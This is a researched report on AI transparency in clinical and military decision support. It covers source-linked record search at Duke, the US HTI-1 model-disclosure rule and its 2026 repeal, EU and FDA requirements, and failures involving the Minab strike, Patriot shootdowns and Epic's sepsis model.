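Scout, developed at Duke University's health system, answers questions about a patient's record and links every claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks in 11 months. The main results describe what users asked for but don't include how often they opened the sources.

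*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, an earlier study by Gao, Balu and colleagues, found that clinical staff finished tasks 37.6% faster with Scout than with the record alone, without a loss of quality. In a pilot described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians also often worked faster with source-linked summaries, without losing accuracy. Neither result separates the effect of the links from that of the summary.

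While testing a discharge summary task before its clinical use, clinicians at Duke found that the model sometimes misread descriptions of medication doses and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. A link to the original note would not have corrected the totals. The team told the model to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses, which also makes the output easier to compare with its source.

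### When a preference is good evidence

People cannot describe errors they never noticed. A doctor who accepted a false statement and never found out cannot know which display would have prevented the mistake. Interviews are therefore likely to produce more good ideas for handling visible false alarms than for preventing over-reliance.

People can also want a feature for reasons unrelated to accuracy. One radiologist liked heatmaps because seeing what the AI saw boosted his confidence. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong caution that heatmaps can look plausible without reliably explaining a prediction or showing it is correct. The experiments with cited answers also showed that people can want sources available without opening them.

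Complaints deserve more weight than praise. A display is unlikely to help users who cannot understand it or will not make the extra click to open it, however informative it is. A small usability test can reveal these problems with little effort and sometimes suggest a remedy.

*Toward a human‐centric co‐design methodology for AI detection of differences* describes a test of a prototype that checks whether each session of radiotherapy delivered the planned dose. The four users valued the AI's certainty score but struggled to tell how low it had to be before they should investigate. Yet all of them immediately noticed a session that the AI had passed with low certainty, and said they would look into it. Designers could highlight sessions like this instead of leaving users to interpret the score. Finding out whether such sessions are more likely to contain an error would require outcome data.

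Clinicians can also help decide what to measure. Those interviewed for *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) were unsure how to judge the accuracy of a tool that extracts data from medical records, because they had no existing set of correct answers. But they could name revealing test cases, such as patients whose cancer stage had changed. A few difficult cases would give a poor estimate of overall accuracy, but with enough labelled examples of each kind, developers could report accuracy for the situations that clinicians recognize as difficult.

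## What happened when US health software had to disclose

From January 2025, US rules required sellers of certified health-record software to disclose the training data, known limits and test results of the predictive tools they supplied with it. This is the largest workplace use of such disclosures so far, and it made several of the clinicians' requests described above legal requirements.

The government has since decided to remove the requirement, effective December 28, 2026. One reason it gave was that it had no public evidence that anyone opened the information. This is weaker evidence against disclosure than it sounds, because nobody had to publish how many people opened the information, and much of it was more useful for choosing a tool than for judging one patient's alert.

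### Duke's Model Facts label

The idea of a standard label for medical AI is older than the rule. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for front-line clinicians. The example label, for Duke's sepsis model Sepsis Watch, gave the model's name and version, what it predicted and from which data, how well it had performed in tests, how to use it and when not to.

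Duke had not trained or evaluated the model on patients in intensive care, so the label advised against using it there without further evaluation. It gave the same advice about other hospitals. The label also warned that the model did not explain high scores, and told users to stop using it if staff raised concerns or the underlying data changed enough to require retraining.

Later papers sometimes cite this perspective article as evidence that such labels improve clinicians' trust, but Sendak and colleagues did not compare trust or decisions between clinicians who had the label and clinicians who didn't. They argued for the label and explained its design.

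Some of the warnings might do more good if they never reached clinicians. A warning that a model is unsuitable for intensive care matters most to whoever configures the software, because the hospital can leave the model switched off there, and then no nurse has to remember the warning.

### What one vendor disclosed before the rule

In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) examined how much hospitals could learn from Epic's own documentation of its models. They checked the documentation of 12 models for the 220 items recommended by 15 published guidelines on reporting prediction models. The typical model's documentation contained 39% of the items that applied to it, and no model's documentation contained as many as half.

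The documents usually stated the model's intended use, defined the outcome it predicted and gave a standard measure of accuracy. Far fewer included warnings about unsuitable uses, results for different groups of patients, tests at outside hospitals or plans for monitoring the model.

The 39% makes the documents look a little worse than they were, because the 220 items come from 15 guidelines and no single guideline includes all of them. A hospital could learn from the documents what a model was for and how well it had done in the developer's tests, but often not where it might fail. The audit measured only what the documents contained, so it can't show whether anyone would have read the missing parts.

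### What the rule required

The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certified health-record software. Its 2024 rule, HTI-1, introduced "source attributes", essentially the entries in a model card, for predictive tools. The rule defined these tools broadly as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Vendors did not have to offer such tools, but those that did had to disclose the attributes, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains.

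The disclosures could have reached most US hospitals and physicians. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified record software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Not all of them used a predictive tool from their record vendor, so fewer would have had any attributes to read.

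ONC proposed 14 attributes but finalized 31, in nine categories, according to Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation by Imposing Requirements for Predictive Decision Support*. The table groups the main ones by type of information. "Fairness" here means how the tool performs for different groups of patients.

| Information | Required for every predictive tool | Vendor could mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|
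| Data | Which patients the training data included, how representative they were, whether they suited the intended setting, and whether the tool used details such as race or age | |
| Limits | Tasks, situations and patients that call for caution; known risks and limitations | |
| Performance | Accuracy and fairness on test data from the same source as the training data | Details and results of outside tests; accuracy and fairness on the hospital's own data; studies of the effect on patients |
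| Upkeep | How the developer monitors accuracy and fairness, and how often | How often the developer updates and corrects the tool |

The rule's biggest weakness, shown in the last column, is that developers could truthfully enter "not available" for 11 of the 31 attributes, including all the ones about performance outside their own data. Hospitals need those figures most, because a model's performance can differ a lot between hospitals, as it did for Epic's sepsis model.

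An entry that reads "not available" is still somewhat useful to a hospital, which then knows it should ask for outside results or run its own test, but it is little help to a doctor who is seeing a patient.

#### Who could see the attributes

According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software had to let "a limited set of identified users" open complete, current descriptions in plain language. A vendor could comply without giving most doctors and nurses access, and without adding anything to the alert itself. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, overstates the requirement by describing it as a display for clinicians at the point of care.

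The same limited group could also edit the attributes or add new ones. A hospital could therefore have added its own test results, making the vendor's description closer to a local track record.

The attributes described a tool in general, so, like an overall accuracy figure, they would have been the same for every patient on the ward. The rule did not require a vendor to show how old the inputs to a particular score were, to flag a patient unlike those in the training data, or to tell the operator afterwards whether an alert had been right.

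HTI-1 required certified software to be able to export data that could have supported performance feedback, but only for evidence-based tools, such as reminders that follow a published guideline, and not for predictive ones. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the data: the advice, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any comment. With outcomes added, these records could show which advice had been right and whether staff had followed it.

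### The decision to remove it

ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed scrapping the source attributes after they had been in force for a year. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, published on December 29, 2025, gives several reasons.

The agency had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or changed a source attribute. Software developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with these attributes. There was also no public evidence that the attributes had affected care, for example by leading a hospital to remove an untested algorithm or check one against its own data. The agency concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals and clinicians.

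The expected savings had not appeared either. In 2024, the agency had estimated that the policy could save up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone, because better-informed hospitals would use sensitive prediction models more. It later found no research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

Developers of certified software also objected, reasonably, that the rule applied to them but not to the many other technology companies selling similar tools. A hospital comparing a record vendor's sepsis model with one from an outside company might find a detailed label for the first and nothing for the second. ASTP/ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to treat the two alike. Removing the label treats developers more equally but leaves the hospital with less information.

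#### The executive orders

Some of the reasons came from a change in federal AI policy, not from whether the labels worked. When ONC adopted HTI-1, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, including one from October 2023 on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025. In another order that month, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, he directed agencies to review actions taken under the October 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

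ASTP/ONC noted that it had proposed the source attributes more than six months before the October 2023 order, but considered the aims of the proposal and the order closely aligned. It also cited two general deregulation orders, one on reducing the cost of federal rules and one on removing barriers to competition.

The agency therefore had strong reasons to remove the requirement regardless of what the evidence about its use showed, so the repeal should not count as further evidence that disclosure failed.

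#### Objections and replies

The proposal, which also covered many other features of record software, drew more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the current decision-support requirements. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

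According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, a large majority of the comments on this point opposed removing the label. Some commenters argued that the label's real readers were the hospital teams responsible for AI governance, purchasing and safety.

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. It removed 14 of the 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 ONC had proposed to remove. But it deleted all the source attributes, for both predictive and evidence-based tools, and removed the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

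In the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but replied that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for federal nondiscrimination rules. "Rarely opened" is a stronger claim than the proposal's "no publicly available evidence". National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* attributes it to reports from developers, so it seems to rest on the same source as before.

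Those developers may well be right about what their customers do, since they are best placed to know how often anyone opened the attributes. But they are not neutral, because they paid to maintain them. Their trade group, the EHR Association (2026), was pleased that the final rule adopted a number of its recommendations.

ONC had a more general reply to the complaint that deregulation moves work from vendors to hospitals. It argued that customers were probably already paying for the features, and that charging for them separately would make the cost of each one visible. Legal 500 points out that ONC also assumes developers will invest their savings instead of lowering prices.

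Cost aside, hospitals differ in their access to information about the software they buy. A large hospital system can insist on seeing a vendor's validation results before signing a contract and pay its own analysts to check them. A small rural hospital may lack both the bargaining power and the analysts. A federal disclosure requirement gave both kinds of hospital the same minimum information.

ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it has not committed to new disclosure requirements. It estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that total covers every change in the rule and does not show what the source attributes cost.

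### Whether the disclosures failed

#### Missing usage data

The lack of public evidence that people used the attributes seems to be weak evidence that nobody did, because their use could easily have gone unreported. HTI-1 did not require vendors to publish how often anyone opened the attributes, and a hospital committee that rejects a tool after reading its label has little reason to announce it.

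In the proposal, ASTP/ONC cited counts from three large vendors to show that clinicians used a different feature, which helps them merge medication lists and other records from outside sources. Epic's customers alone had reconciled 66 million medications. The counts came from real-world testing results that vendors had to report for 2024, the year before the source-attribute requirement began. The agency offered no comparable count for source attributes.

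Such counts will be harder to get, because HTI-5 also limits the reporting of real-world tests to the interfaces programs use to exchange data.

#### A short trial

The requirement was also still new. The developers' letter that ASTP/ONC cited on users' lack of time and background dates from April 2025, less than four months after the requirement took effect, and the proposal followed in December. Hospitals may need longer than that to review the tools they already have, let alone replace one, and research on the results would take longer still.

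The $3 billion estimate covered ten years, so it is not surprising that no savings were visible after one. At a steady rate, the benefits would have been at most $300 million in the first year, spread across thousands of hospitals. They were more likely to start near zero and grow as hospitals changed their tools.

Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50% chance the labels were useful, and a 20% chance that public evidence would appear within a year if they were. Finding none should lower their estimate from 50% to about 44%. If the chance of evidence appearing were 80%, the estimate would fall to about 17%. The 20% figure seems more realistic for a first year in which nobody had to collect the data.

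The requirement had been in force for almost 22 months by the time of the final rule. A hospital could have bought or rejected a tool because of its label by then, so the silence is somewhat more informative, but it still doesn't show how many did.

#### Why the agency may be right about clinicians

The claim that clinicians rarely read the attributes is plausible even without usage data. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source link, and reading source attributes took more effort. There were 31 of them, they could be several clicks away, and many clinicians may not have had access.

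Reading the disclosures would not often have changed a decision either. A doctor who learns that a model's training data came from large teaching hospitals still has to work out what that means for a particular patient. HTI-1 required plain language, but not practical advice like that given to pathologists with the prostate cancer assistant.

Any failure was therefore mostly a failure of general documentation that was not shown where decisions were made. It provides very little evidence about the effects of warning users that a case is unfamiliar or showing the age of a blood test beside a score, because the rule required neither.

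### Buyers and operators

The people who choose an AI tool and the people who act on its advice need different information. A buyer decides whether the tool is good enough, where in the hospital to use it and how sensitive to make it, with weeks to do so and a statistician to call on. An operator decides whether a particular alert is right, and may have only a minute. General facts about training data and test results are therefore much more useful to the buyer.

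ASTP/ONC forecast that the $3 billion in savings would come from hospitals buying more sensitive sepsis models, which does not require nurses to look at the attributes. Even if nurses and doctors ignored the attributes, the savings could still be achievable. The agency's statement about missing evidence also covered administrators, but the developers' reports were about clinical users during care.

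The number of times people open a label is also a poor measure of its value to buyers. At the rate in Tuttle and colleagues' data, 33 sepsis cases per 1,000 stays, a hospital with 20,000 stays a year would have 660 patients with sepsis. If all five members of a committee there read two labels, the usage log would show ten views. If those labels led them to pick a model that catches 70% of cases instead of 60%, with no more false alerts, the software would flag 66 more patients with sepsis every year.

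There is some evidence that hospitals meant to use the attributes this way. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance handbook for academic medical centers, requires them on the intake checklist for new clinical AI tools. This requirement is evidence of intent, not of results, because a committee can file the attributes without letting them affect its decision.

Several things also limited the label's value to buyers. The rule called for evidence of accuracy but did not set a single measure, so two vendors could report figures that were hard to compare. Vendors' figures may also be too favorable, as outside tests of Epic's original sepsis model suggested. A hospital that has already bought one company's record software may find that company's tools much easier to install than a competitor's, so it may have little choice between tools, although it can still leave a tool switched off.

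HTI-1's attributes were also much harder to interpret than the data-quality label that helped online workers choose a system in Erlei and colleagues' experiment. But a hospital committee has much more time and expertise than those workers had.

#### After December 2026

Vendors may keep showing the attributes even without a certification requirement, but the information could go out of date. A label that describes an earlier version of a model could be worse than no label, because a hospital may assume the old test results apply to the current software.

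Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. It also recommends that hospitals monitor the tools themselves and record the alerts their staff override. These records would be a start on performance feedback, but an override shows only that a clinician disagreed with the AI, so the hospital would also have to find out who was right.

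Federal nondiscrimination rules still give hospitals a reason to ask for some of this information. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. HTI-1 required vendors to disclose the use of many such inputs. That requirement no longer applies from the end of December, but the hospitals' obligation continues.

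### European and FDA requirements

The European Union's AI Act treats buyers and operators separately. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to give instructions to the deployer, which in health care would usually be the hospital. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and information about the data used to train and test it. HTI-1 required similar disclosures.

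Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it in use can understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. This aim is more demanding than making a document available, and closer to calibrated trust. But the article doesn't specify which display would achieve it, and awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent that bias.

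These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Under the Act, they were originally due to start in August 2027 for AI in regulated products and in August 2026 for a separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than August 2028 for regulated products and December 2027 for the listed uses. Europe therefore has no experience yet that could provide the evidence missing from the American trial.

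In the United States, the FDA first considers whether software counts as a medical device. The law excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from that category if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on the software. This gives developers an incentive to inform the operator, because good disclosure can help keep a product out of device regulation.

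The FDA's 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, recommended describing the intended patients, the required inputs, how the algorithm works and the results of clinical testing. It also recommended showing relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. This information could help an operator doubt a particular output, but HTI-1 had no equivalent recommendation or requirement. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, but the legal test of independent review remains.

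For AI tools that do count as devices, FDA draft guidance from January 2025 suggested a model card as one way to inform users and included an example, but such guidance is not binding. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's device review. Hospitals using those tools will depend on what vendors choose to tell them or what the hospitals have negotiated.

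## Accidents and failures where the information was missing or unused

US missiles hit an Iranian school in 2026, and Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. In both cases, someone in the organization already had information that might have prevented the mistake. A display could have shown it to the operators, but only if the information had reached the software and the operators had time to use it. The third case, Epic's first sepsis model, was a slower failure, in which hospitals used the model for about three years before anyone outside the company published a test of it.

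### The age of the data: the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, two Tomahawk missiles struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March but, according to Newsweek, had still not published its findings on November 26. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to withhold them until after the elections at the earliest. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials involved in the inquiry. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran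 school years before strike* largely repeat Bloomberg's account, so they do not independently confirm it.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Walls separated the school from the base by about 2017, and play markings were visible in 2018 | Commercial satellite images |
| An analyst noted the changes in 2019, in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Unnamed officials |
| Targeting staff used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school | New York Times report, relayed by The Free Press Journal |
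| Some staff expected the Maven software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence | Unnamed officials |
| There is no evidence that Maven was at fault | Palantir, which makes it |

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs to help staff choose targets and coordinate operations. Staff used to spend hours preparing target lists, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes. According to the officials, the site was entered into Maven with its old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

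It is unclear whether Maven displayed the age of the imagery. If it didn't, showing the date might have helped, although the date alone would not have revealed a school. Someone would still have had to notice the date, ask for a newer image and hold back the target until it arrived.

Checking the targets with old images seems feasible for an attack planned in advance. For example, if 300 of 1,000 targets had images more than five years old, and comparing each with a recent image took ten minutes, ten analysts could finish in five hours. But if nearly every target had old images, the dates would not help analysts decide which to check first, and commanders in a hurry might have gone ahead despite the old dates.

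Zee News reports that analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody corrected the targeting database. A "last reviewed" date could therefore have made the record look current when its contents were long out of date. The reported age of the imagery is also puzzling, because a seven-year-old picture would date from about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared. The image may have been older than reported, or it may not have shown those details.

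No display in Maven could have shown the analyst's note if the note never reached the data Maven used. A list of sources might even have done harm by looking complete.

A notice that the software did not check for outdated intelligence might have been more useful than a date. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If the officials are right, some people using Maven believed otherwise and could have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The notice would have contradicted that belief, but whether it would have been enough depends on why they held it, which is unclear.

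A person familiar with the work said that Palantir has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders don't know how many errors it missed or how many sound targets it flagged, so they can't judge how well it works.

### Known limits: the Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks, classifies and can shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members.

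#### The Tornado

According to the British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the crew. Their equipment sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

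The symbol showed the computer's conclusion but not its weaknesses. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The lack of a reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The battery could send the encrypted identification signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor information about other aircraft nearby.

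#### What the Army knew and what crews learned

The Army had many warnings that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* reports of near misses in the 1991 Gulf War and similar incidents in later tests. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defense, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, also reported that the encrypted identification system had performed badly in many exercises.

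Crews, however, learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry found that their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. Crews may have heard informally about earlier errors, but according to Hawley, the Army's official stance was that they should trust the Patriot without question.

That rule was especially bad in this war because missiles were so much rarer than friendly flights. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 alarms, nearly a third, would have been false. Two of the 11 actual engagements destroyed friendly aircraft. A crew that knew the Patriot classified almost every aircraft correctly could still have trusted an alarm far too much.

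#### Whether a warning would have helped

A general notice that the system could make mistakes would probably have done little to help people who thought a missile was about to hit them. A warning that the unencrypted codes were missing, so a friendly aircraft might not reply, would have been more likely to help. In the combat-identification experiments described earlier, people relied on an aid more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was.

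The inquiry concluded that the crew could probably have avoided firing on the Tornado by waiting, even without identifying it, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, so crews would have needed training on when to accept that risk.

The strongest evidence that a missing display mattered comes from the Tornado's cockpit. The crew had checked their identification switches and had no sign that the equipment had failed. Procedures existed for returning without it, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the fault. A warning light would have alerted them with more than a minute to act, although it might not have saved them, because the instructions for such flights were misleading. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended changing the Tornado so that every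 failure of the identification equipment triggered a cockpit warning.

#### The F-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to give themselves a chance to check again before firing. They left the Patriot's engagement software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile at the expected location, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to the F-18.

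The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the order would effectively give permission to fire. A message such as "automatic mode: a ready launcher will fire" could plausibly have prevented the shot. It would have corrected the misunderstanding about what the system would do next, and no one would have had to work out in seconds whether the track was real.

The Army later accepted that the Patriot was not always right, added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley notes that the Army did not substantially lengthen the training and that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

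### Past performance: Epic's first sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The company's information sheet listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 50%. A busy reader could easily misread an AUC of 80% as meaning that 80% of alerts are right.

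Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it flagged 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official quality measures and left out scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the clinically meaningful one.

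Timing mattered because a model can look accurate by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, in which the model appeared accurate when judged on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined two county emergency departments. Its counts imply that the model raised an alert in 41% of visits involving sepsis, but its sensitivity was only 14.7% within a six-hour window. An operator would need to know which figure a display showed.

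#### What a local record could have told staff

The Michigan results can be restated as performance feedback that nurses and doctors might have used. Sepsis occurred in about 6.6% of all stays, 12% of stays with an alert and 5.4% of stays without one. The absence of an alert was therefore little reassurance, and anyone who relied on it would have risked an omission error. The AUC on the information sheet did not show this.

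The hospital could have acted on these figures by changing the threshold, using another screening method or switching the model off. But nobody could have used them, or any overall record, to pick out the one alert in eight that was right. MedCity News (2021) quoted a concern that the alerts were causing nurses "moral distress", because each one made them wonder whether they were failing a patient. With a local record, the nurses might at least have known how often the alarm was false.

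The study measured the model's accuracy and does not show that anyone made a worse decision because of the developer's figures. Clinicians may never have seen the information sheet, or may have learned to ignore the alerts. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The model did have some value, since it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

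#### The second version

Epic replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic released the second version of its sepsis algorithm, which uses a different type of model, in 2022. The table compares the two versions. Its last two rows use results from the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues.

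| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 76–83% | 83–86% |
| AUC at four health systems | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Flagged stays that involved sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version performed better at every site, and this time the outside results were consistent with Epic's figures. One reason may be that Epic and the outside researchers now defined sepsis the same way.

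The 2026 study's figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would therefore have caught only about 42% of all cases. A display that gave the 60% without mentioning this exclusion would make omission errors more likely.

More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025. Its accuracy varied widely in the outside tests that Tuttle and colleagues cite, with AUCs from 47% to 83%. Staff at those hospitals would need a track record for their own site and version.

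### What accident evidence cannot show

Knowing how a case ended makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to stop the missile after launch in the F-18 case, and recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. Hindsight also affects how people see the satellite pictures of Minab, because a painted wall and a football pitch are easy to recognize as parts of a school once someone has said they are. A fairer test would give targeting staff a mix of good and bad targets, with and without the proposed display, and count how many of each they questioned.

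Serious accidents also tend to have several causes, and removing any one of them might prevent the accident. The Tornado inquiry listed eight contributory factors, from the battery's rules of engagement to the aircraft's route. Caplin (2004), the British defense minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. Old intelligence and haste both contributed at Minab. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to civilian-harm units had also reduced US Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from those units had reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake. So even if a display could have prevented an accident, it may not be the best remedy. Tighter missile criteria or a connected database might have worked without anyone having to notice a warning.

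The biggest gap in the evidence is the number of cases that ended well. If Patriot crews saw 100 false tracks and rejected 98, the two shootdowns were rare failures by people who usually recognized a false alarm. If they saw three and fired at two, the existing display was clearly inadequate. The accident reports would be the same in either case. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, but that is not a count of false tracks. Judging a new warning would also require knowing how many crews had it and fired anyway.

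Accident reports are even less likely to reveal the harm from too little trust. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. No more came, so the restriction did no visible harm. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that no central system requires reports when faulty AI leads to poor care in hospitals. If a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis alert, the result may look like an ordinary late diagnosis.
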